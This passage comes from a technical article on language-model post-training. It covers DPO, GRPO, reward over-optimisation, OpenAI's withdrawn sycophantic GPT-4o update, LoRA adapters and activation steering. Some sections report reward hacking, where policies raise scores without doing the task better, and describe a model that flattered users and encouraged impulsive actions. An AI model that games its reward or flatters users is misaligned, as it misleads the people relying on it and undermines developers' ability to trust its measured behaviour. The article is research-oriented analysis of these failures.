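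In the original DPO experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters (small by current standards), DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO. It matched or exceeded PPO's output quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The mathematical equivalence between DPO and RLHF applies to the ideal solution, under the Bradley–Terry assumption. When trained on a fixed set of pairs, DPO gets no feedback on new kinds of reply that the policy begins to produce during training. PPO gets this feedback from a reward model, which may score the new replies wrongly.

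### GRPO and rewards that a program can check

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's fresh replies and clipping but drops the value function. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and the group's average reward replaces the value function's estimate:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

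Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem eight times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces rare successes more strongly. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage, so a faulty step in a solution that reaches the right answer also becomes more likely.

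The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. GRPO raised the scores of DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model by 4.2 to 6.4 percentage points on four benchmarks of step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

The rewards in this example come from a program, not a reward model. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or runs tests on code. These are called verifiable rewards, and reinforcement learning with them is not RLHF because the score is not based on human preferences. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with GRPO and fixed rules for accuracy and format. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model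 because it had found that large-scale training with one may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better.

Checking replies with a program avoids the errors of a learned score, but someone still has to choose what to check. A program could test whether a reply about the Australian capital mentions Canberra, but not whether the correction is tactful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies reward hacking as the common failure in training agents too, and reports that checking their behaviour is often the main obstacle. In one of its examples, the reward is based on comparing an agent's answer with stored web pages. If those pages are out of date, the agent is rewarded for confidently retrieving an outdated fact.

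| | Replies used in training | Source of the signal | Networks besides the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | New ones each round | Usually a reward model | Reference model, reward model, value function |
| DPO | A fixed set of pairs | Raters' choices | Reference model |
| GRPO | A new group for each prompt | Reward model or program | Reference model if the KL penalty stays, reward model if no program does the scoring |

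GRPO's usual objective still contains the KL penalty, as in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which applies the method to the game of Go. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration. This makes sense when a program checks the answers, because its checks stay reliable far from the reference model, where a learned score does not. However, the penalty also helps keep replies varied, and that reason for using it still applies.

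### What developers report using in 2026

DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, base their reinforcement learning on GRPO, according to their 2026 technical reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each domain, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to check.

For the remaining tasks, DeepSeek no longer uses a conventional reward model that outputs a single number. Instead, the policy itself judges replies against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as write. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs only a small set of human annotations. An obvious risk is that a network judging its own replies could miss the same errors it makes when writing.

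DeepSeek then merges the specialists by on-policy distillation. The final model writes replies, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. The loss is a weighted sum over more than ten teachers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{E_i})$$

In RLHF the KL divergence keeps a policy near its starting point, but here it pulls the model towards its teachers. DeepSeek replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this method. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) follows the same sequence with no new algorithms and attributes essentially all of its gains to better training data and environments.

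Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a reasoning stage in which the model writes 32 answers to each problem, and judge models or automatic checks mark them right or wrong. Z.ai removes the KL penalty to speed up improvement, and uses clipping that allows a token's probability to rise by 28% but fall by only 20%. Small technical faults can ruin such a run. One component, which selected the earlier tokens to attend to, gave slightly different results each time it processed the same input, and performance collapsed after a few steps. Z.ai fixed this by replacing the component with a deterministic version.

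GLM-5's later stage, for general conversation, combines rules, reward models that output a number, and generative judges. According to Z.ai, rules are precise but cover few cases, and numerical reward models score more consistently than generative judges but are easier to exploit. A final round of distillation recovers skills that degraded over the successive stages.

Some open models, including the three that Yang and colleagues studied, use DPO or a variant of it. Two companies are also too few to represent the whole industry. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources, but does not name an algorithm.

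### What RLHF achieved in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the clearest public demonstration of what RLHF adds, because Ouyang and colleagues compared each stage of training with the one before. Contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size.

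Prompting and supervised fine-tuning achieved much of that gain on their own. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt. This was a serious baseline, since two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prompt and used the one that led to the highest reward score. Supervised fine-tuning did better than prompting, but InstructGPT still won 73% of the time against a supervised model of 175 billion parameters, which is the best estimate of what learning from comparisons added. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had.

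On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's output contained made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training had mostly made the model better at following instructions. It still sometimes treated false premises in an instruction as true, which is the weakness in the Sydney example.

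RLHF also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag and a French-to-English translation test. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a pretraining term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim pretrain}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

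The γ term keeps training the policy to predict ordinary text while it learns to earn reward. This made the drops in score smaller on every benchmark without reducing contractors' preference for the model. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

Raising β was simpler but worked worse. It cut the reward substantially, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. A likely reason is that the penalty only measures drift on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which here came from OpenAI's customers, so it does little to directly protect abilities that those prompts rarely require.

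### When a higher score means a worse reply

The other purpose of the KL penalty is to prevent over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of fresh judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model instead. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's replies.

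They tested two kinds of optimisation. One was PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the weights alone, generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores:

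$$R_{best\text{-}of\text{-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{RL}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the methods, and the starting policy scores zero. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score falls more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

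Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, where the KL divergence is about 6, and then used it to correctly predict the results up to 60,000 replies, where the divergence is about 10. They are more cautious about the reinforcement learning formula, which cannot be right very close to the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

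Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, which then declined more slowly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models performed little better than chance. Making the policy larger did not make over-optimisation worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are hardly enough to establish a trend.

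For a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It made training settle earlier, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run sooner. This is compatible with the exact solution above, which maximises the reward in its formula at a given distance, because that reward was the proxy here. The researchers warn that the finding may depend on their training settings.

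Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised, and the same caution applies to comparing a trained model with a steered one.

Some of the shortfall comes from noise. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent random error of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, a reply that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point better than the mean. Selecting for the proxy would still raise quality, but only half as much as it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute an actual fall in quality mainly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen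 policies produce very long answers in other experiments.

They expected regular retraining of the reward model on new replies to help. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a run into *k* rounds would raise the final gold score by *b·d·*log *k*. They had not tested this prediction. Their setup leaves out the gap between raters' choices and what people want, which Wen and colleagues' experiment showed.

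Since then, developers have changed the reward itself as well as limiting how far they optimise it. To counter exploitation, DeepSeek avoided using a neural reward model for R1-Zero, and Z.ai combined three types of reward. Z.ai also found that optimising only on text written by models tends to produce verbose, formulaic replies, so it added answers by human experts as examples of style. These are the developers' reasons for their designs, and they are weaker evidence than a measured curve like Gao and colleagues'. The policies Gao and colleagues tested in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

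### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how a reward can go wrong in a widely used product. By the company's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published two accounts of the problem, the first on April 29, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and the second on May 2.

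The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the new model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

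In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The second account is more specific. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

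The formula for the ideal policy shows how this could happen. In an invented example, the reference model corrects the user half the time, β is 1, and the main signal scores the correction 1 point above the agreeable reply. The ideal policy then corrects the user 73% of the time. If a signal from user ratings is added that favours the agreeable reply by 1.5 points, that reply scores 0.5 points higher overall, and corrections fall to 38%, although the main signal has not changed. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave the signals or a test of each change separately, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

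Before launch, the new model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. But the measures in such tests include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the reward, so a model trained to please users would likely do well. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial liked it, which it later called the wrong decision.

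OpenAI then promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process and to block a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some launches, and said it would change how it uses feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction carries heavy weight.

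## Adapters: fine-tuning a small set of added weights

PPO, DPO and GRPO determine how training computes an update, but not which weights the update changes. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to store each weight, its gradient (the direction and size of the next correction) and, with the common optimiser Adam, two running averages of past gradients. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the total for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory. Each version trained this way also takes another 350 gigabytes to store. Adapters avoid most of this extra memory and storage because the original weights stay frozen.

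### From bottleneck layers to LoRA

Houlsby and colleagues proposed the original design in 2019. They inserted small extra layers into the network, two in each transformer layer. Such an adapter takes a vector *h* of *d* numbers, compresses it to *r* numbers, applies a nonlinear function *f*, expands the result back to *d* numbers and adds it to *h*:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{up}\, f(W_{down}\, h)$$

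The narrow middle gives the bottleneck adapter its name. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 64, its two matrices hold 524,288 weights.

Bottleneck adapters slow the model down because a GPU must finish computing the preceding layers before it can compute the added ones. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on a single 128-token input and found that Houlsby's adapter layers raised the time by 30%, from 19.8 to 25.8 milliseconds. When the model processed 16 inputs of 256 tokens each at once, the increase was 8%.

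LoRA avoids this delay by dropping the nonlinear function and placing two thin matrices beside an existing weight matrix *W* instead of after it. For an input *x*, the layer now computes:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

*A* turns the input into *r* numbers, and *B* turns those into a vector of the output's size. Training changes only *A* and *B*. *A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so *BA* is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the reference model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each one is multiplied by the other. The constant α sets the strength of the adapter. Dividing α by *r* reduces the need to retune the training settings when the developer changes the rank.

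### What rank means

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The simplest adapter has rank 1, so *B* is a single column and *A* a single row:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad BA=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\\6&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 5, 2), *Ax* is 3 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the adapter adds (5, 10, 0) before scaling. Every input gives a multiple of (1, 2, 0), so the input only determines how much of that direction the adapter adds. A rank-1 adapter is therefore closely related to a steering vector. A rank-8 adapter can add any mixture of eight directions.

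A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 4,096 weights in *A* and the same number in *B*, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% of the matrix's count. The adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank, and at rank 2,048 it would have as many weights as the matrix it modifies.

Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at rank 4 to two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3. The file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. On a test of turning questions into database queries, their larger LoRA configuration scored 74.0% and full fine-tuning scored 73.8%. Rank made little difference on that task: accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. They did not expect such low ranks to work for every task, and suggested that a task in a language absent from pretraining would need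 a much larger change to the weights.

### QLoRA, merging and swapping

Most of the memory LoRA still needs goes to the frozen model. QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, stores each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of 16. It converts the weights back to higher precision for each calculation, and training updates only the adapter.

Full fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion parameters takes an estimated 780 gigabytes of memory, or 12 bytes per weight, for 16-bit weights and gradients and two 32-bit averages. Freezing the weights reduces this to 130 gigabytes plus a small amount for the adapter, and storing the frozen weights in 4 bits reduces the 130 to about 33. Activations need additional memory in all three cases.

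Rounding the weights this coarsely could make the fine-tuned model worse, and the early evidence was mixed. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) summarise two studies in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. In one, QLoRA matched full fine-tuning on a general-knowledge test with Llama 1 models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. In the other, which used Llama 2 models and a wider set of tests, QLoRA did worse than full fine-tuning.

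After training, a developer can merge a LoRA adapter into the model by computing *W* + (α/*r*)*BA* and storing the result. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. To switch tasks, the developer subtracts this adapter and adds another. Keeping the adapter separate requires a little extra computation for every reply, but allows one copy of the base model to serve users who need different adapters. A company could load an adapter that makes the model correct mistakes when it runs a medical information service, and leave it off in a tool for writing fiction, where a character may believe that Sydney is Australia's capital.

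### Learning less and forgetting less

Hu and colleagues tested fairly narrow tasks. Biderman and colleagues chose code and mathematics, which are harder. They trained Llama 2 7B on either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or about 100,000 to 400,000 questions with answers, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each method. The table gives the best scores on programming problems and school mathematics problems.

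| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

Rank 256 is unusually high. At the more common ranks of 16 and 64, LoRA reached only 35.8% and 41.7% on the code questions after four passes through the data. But even low ranks matched full fine-tuning on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of conversations and tasks. That collection is much closer to what a developer would use to change an assistant's manner.

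LoRA also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After training on raw code, the LoRA model averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and school science, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model. After training on mathematics, the difference was less than one percentage point. LoRA models also wrote more varied programs across 50 attempts at the same problem.

LoRA may have forgotten less only because it had learned less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this by comparing models that fitted the new task equally well. LoRA still forgot less, although the paper notes that this is not guaranteed.

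Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the learning rates that taught the new skill best, and that full fine-tuning also forgets less at a lower rate. They trained GPT-2 small and Llama 2 7B at many learning rates. For any LoRA model, they could find a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. When they compared only the rates that taught the new skill best, they reproduced the earlier result.

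Their 7-billion-parameter test used mathematics data, on which Biderman and colleagues had also found a slightly better trade-off for full fine-tuning. LoRA had its clearest advantage on code, and that result has been overturned only on GPT-2 small, a tiny model. LoRA may well protect old abilities in ordinary use, but training more gently provides some of that protection on its own.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

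Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, gives two conditions under which LoRA performs about as well as full fine-tuning. The adapters must cover all the weight matrices, especially those in the feed-forward blocks, and they must have enough parameters for the amount of information in the training data.

The company tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate each time. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA lowered the loss along almost the same curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse at rank 256 than adapters on the feed-forward blocks at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adapting only attention, as Hu and colleagues did, is therefore a poor default.

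Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, but cannot fully explain why. A developer who uses the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA will therefore underestimate how well LoRA can perform. Large batches (many examples per update) also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising LoRA's rank did not help.

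For the second condition, Thinking Machines roughly estimates that memorising a data set takes at most about 1 bit per token and that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter for every matrix in Llama 2 7B has about 640 million parameters, so it could hold about 1.3 billion bits. That is far less than the 20 billion bits that might be needed for the 20 billion tokens of raw text in Biderman and colleagues' experiments, where LoRA did fall short. But the estimate fails for their code questions, which came to 73 million tokens and should fit at rank 16, yet LoRA needed rank 256 to catch up with full fine-tuning. Capacity is evidently not the only factor, and Thinking Machines judged its supervised runs by loss, not by whether the model's code worked.

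A smaller test fits the estimate better. Baseten (2025), which sells AI infrastructure, trained models to write clinical notes and found that adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept up. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest, since it announced a LoRA training service within days of its post, as Kellogg (2025) notes in *ThinkyMachines*.

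LoRA also needs less computation per training step. For an *N*-by-*N* matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3*N*² multiplications per token: *N*² to compute the output and 2*N*² to compute gradients. LoRA skips the gradient for *W* and takes 2*N*² + 6*Nr* multiplications at rank *r*. With *N* = 4,096, that is 67% of the full amount at rank 8 and 79% at rank 256. In practice, this does not always make training faster. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size, whereas Hu and colleagues reported a 25% speed-up on GPT-3.

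### A supervised test with worse behaviour at lower loss

In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found a case where LoRA did badly although it seemed to meet both conditions. They trained models to guide customers through branching procedures, such as asking for missing details before offering a booking. The models saw only example conversations, not the flowcharts behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played the customer in 200 conversations per model and graded from 1 to 5 how well the model followed the procedure.

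| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking, 14 steps | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support, 14 steps | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims, 55 steps | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, full fine-tuning still scored higher in every comparison, but by smaller margins. On insurance claims, for example, it scored 4.17, compared with 3.15 for rank-32 LoRA.

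The adapters covered all the matrices in each layer and used ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines recommends. Capacity was not an obvious problem either, since by the 2-bit estimate the rank-32 travel adapter could have memorised its 1,912 conversations even if each had been 27,000 tokens long. By loss alone, this LoRA adapter was better than the fully trained model, with 0.81 against 0.89 on unseen conversations.

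Dennis and colleagues conclude that procedures need a high-rank change to the weights. Full fine-tuning had altered the weights in so many directions that the best rank-128 approximation captured only 43% to 51% of the change, measured by its squared size. LoRA therefore could not have copied that solution, but a different low-rank solution may still exist. Biderman and colleagues had found similarly high ranks in their own models and also cautioned that their result did not rule one out.

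Other explanations are possible. Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and all their models came from the Qwen family. They also describe choosing the best checkpoint for full fine-tuning, but list the LoRA runs only as 20 passes through the data. LoRA's loss on unseen conversations was lowest after the third pass, so if they graded the final LoRA models, overfitting could account for part of the gap, and perhaps for the lower travel score at rank 128. Even so, the gap on insurance claims is large enough to make full fine-tuning worth testing alongside LoRA when training a model on long procedures. Getting a chat model to correct a user's mistake is probably an easier change, since the model can already do it.

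### Why reinforcement learning needs so little rank

Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. It argues that this is because a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most about one bit per answer, whatever its length. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so the model had at most about 320,000 bits to absorb, while a rank-1 adapter for the whole of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters.

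Kazakov and Javat tested this in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) by training the base version of Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 5,399 very hard mathematics problems. They used the same learning rate at every rank.

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 77.3% |

The results support the claim about low ranks, but training collapsed at ranks 128 and 256. Thinking Machines had seen no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Larger batches made the problem worse. When the batch size doubled, the rank 64 result fell to 8.7%, and a repeat with a different random seed gave almost the same figure.

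The two teams' results may disagree because they used different training settings. Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rate at each rank and held it constant during a run. In Kazakov and Javat's main setup, a constant learning rate made every method collapse, so they lowered it gradually, and they made only one pass through the data. They acknowledge that tuning each rank separately could move the point of collapse. For reinforcement learning, a low rank looks like the safer starting point, and it trains fewer weights.

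DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 84.0% in the main run. Over three seeds it averaged 74.4%, against 73.2% for full fine-tuning. Both methods' scores varied by 7 points or more between seeds, so DoRA has no clear advantage here.

### RLHF through LoRA

A reward model's score can carry more information than a right-or-wrong mark, but not enough to change the argument much. If the score had 256 distinct levels, each reply would supply at most 8 bits, and the run described above would supply at most about 2.6 million bits.

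Sidahmed and colleagues attached adapters to the attention matrices of both the reward model and the policy, and for text tasks they trained less than 0.1% of the parameters. They used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. The six data sets cover harmless replies, helpful replies, two kinds of summary, operating a phone's interface and answering questions about images. The table gives results for the largest model they trained on text, PaLM 2 S, with LoRA at rank 16.

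| Task | Reward model, all weights | Reward model, LoRA | Policy, all weights | Policy, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 76.6% | 75.0% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Helpful replies | 83.2% | 81.3% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 78.7% | 77.0% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Chat summaries | not tested | not tested | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Phone interface | 93.1% | 92.2% | 81.6% | 86.4% |

The reward model columns show accuracy. The policy columns show how often a larger model, PaLM 2 L, judged a reply harmless, an action correct, or a reply better than a baseline's. Sidahmed and colleagues compared its judgements with people's on 50 samples. At rank 16, the LoRA reward models were one or two points less accurate than the fully trained ones on every task, though at rank 4 they were more accurate on two of the tasks. The tests on questions about images used Gemini Pro. Full RLHF improved accuracy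 on these questions by 5.5 points, and the best LoRA policy improved it by 3.9.

Small models did worse with LoRA. The smallest version of PaLM 2 won 31.7% of comparisons on Reddit summaries after LoRA training and 48.4% after full training. For each task, both kinds of policy learned from the same fixed reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether small errors in a LoRA reward model add to those of a LoRA policy.

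LoRA cut peak memory to 43–74% of what full fine-tuning needs for reward models, and to 74–80% for reinforcement learning. Reward models trained 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast, and policies 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. The speedup is smaller in reinforcement learning because much of the time goes into generating and scoring replies, which LoRA does not speed up. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes another experiment using PPO on LLaMA 7B, in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full RLHF and used much less memory.

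### Combining adapters, and what an adapter cannot fix

Because adapters are just additions to the weights, it is tempting to train one for each trait and add them together:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

Ostermann and colleagues say that combining several LoRA modules cleanly remains challenging, and the formula suggests why. The second adapter also acts on prompts meant for the first, unless *A*₂*x* is zero for them, so later layers receive a sum of changes that did not occur in either adapter's training. Adding the thin matrices separately is worse, since (*B*₁ + *B*₂)(*A*₁ + *A*₂) also contains the cross terms *B*₁*A*₂ and *B*₂*A*₁, which neither adapter was trained with.

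An adapter for warmth and one for correcting mistakes might partly cancel each other out when combined, even if each had passed its own tests, because warmth training made models more sycophantic in the experiment described earlier. A developer who wanted both would have to test the combination or train a single adapter on both sets of examples.

An adapter also cannot make up for bad training examples or a bad reward. If a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity to store what a model learns about mathematics through reinforcement learning, it surely has enough to store a habit of agreeing with the user.

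LoRA tends to keep a model close to its starting point but doesn't guarantee it, so it can't replace the KL penalty, as some have suggested according to Biderman and colleagues. Rank limits the number of directions in which each matrix can change, not the size of the change. Multiplying *B* by 100 makes the adapter's effect on the layer's output 100 times as large without changing its rank. A developer who trains an adapter on a learned reward can therefore still over-optimise that reward, and needs a KL penalty or a well-chosen stopping point as much as in full RLHF.

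## Steering: changing activations while the model runs

The simplest kind of activation steering works like a rank-1 adapter that adds its direction by the same amount for every input. Such a crude edit can work only if moving activations in a single direction changes the behaviour consistently.

### Concepts as directions

The usual reason for expecting this is the linear representation hypothesis. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) define it as the claim that language models represent concepts as fixed directions in activation space. If so, the direction for sycophancy would be the same whether the user is wrong about Australia or about tax. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found such directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment.

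If the hypothesis holds, the dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how much of the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation produces more of it. Steering requires only that adding the direction works for the behaviour, inputs and strengths in question. It can work even if the model also represents sycophancy elsewhere, or represents other concepts non-linearly.

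Hsu and colleagues found that directions that steer a model well can be poor detectors of the corresponding concept. They trained rank-1 LoRA adapters and rank-1 edits to activations to produce behaviours such as writing code in C++, then used the learned directions as detectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the LoRA directions classified 72% of prompts correctly on average across layers, against 67% for random directions. Directions from a probe, a classifier trained on activations to recognise the concept, reached 95%. Successful steering alone therefore does not prove that researchers have found the model's own representation of the concept.

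### A steering vector in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the method. Suppose a researcher takes two questions in which the user makes a mistake and, for each, records the activation at one layer for a sycophantic reply and for a correction.

| | Sycophantic reply | Correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
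| Question 2 | (5, 4) | (1, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Average | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

The difference-in-means vector *v* is (3, 1). The second activation value is higher by 2 for question 2, whichever reply follows, perhaps because it reflects the topic. This difference cancels out because both means use the same questions.

Subtraction cannot remove anything that consistently accompanies sycophancy. If the sycophantic replies were also warmer, part of *v* may represent warmth, and steering with it will also change the tone. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier case in which a happiness vector made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

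During generation, software replaces each activation *h* with:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose a new conversation gives *h* = (4, 2). With a coefficient α of −0.5, the result is (2.5, 1.5), and with −1 it is (1, 1), which matches one of the recorded corrections. With −5 it is (−11, −3), far from any activation in the table. The later layers learned to process ordinary activations, so there is no reason to expect this one to produce a firmer correction. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) found that large coefficients made the model's text worse, and they limited the range they used.

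Coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because researchers scale their vectors differently. The vector (3, 1) has a length of about 3.16. Hsu and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, so they would need a coefficient of about −3.16 to make the same change as −1 makes with the original vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues set the added vector's length as a multiple of the average activation's length, so their coefficients at least indicate the relative size of the change.

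### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

The best layer for steering is usually in the middle of the model. Early layers have not yet computed whether a reply is sycophantic, and late layers may already have used that information. In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for refusing and complying separated suddenly at layer 10. Steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in this model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. A vector taken from layer 13 of the smaller model also worked at several other layers, but its effect dropped steeply at around layer 17. They compared layers at only one steering strength, so a different layer might work best at another.

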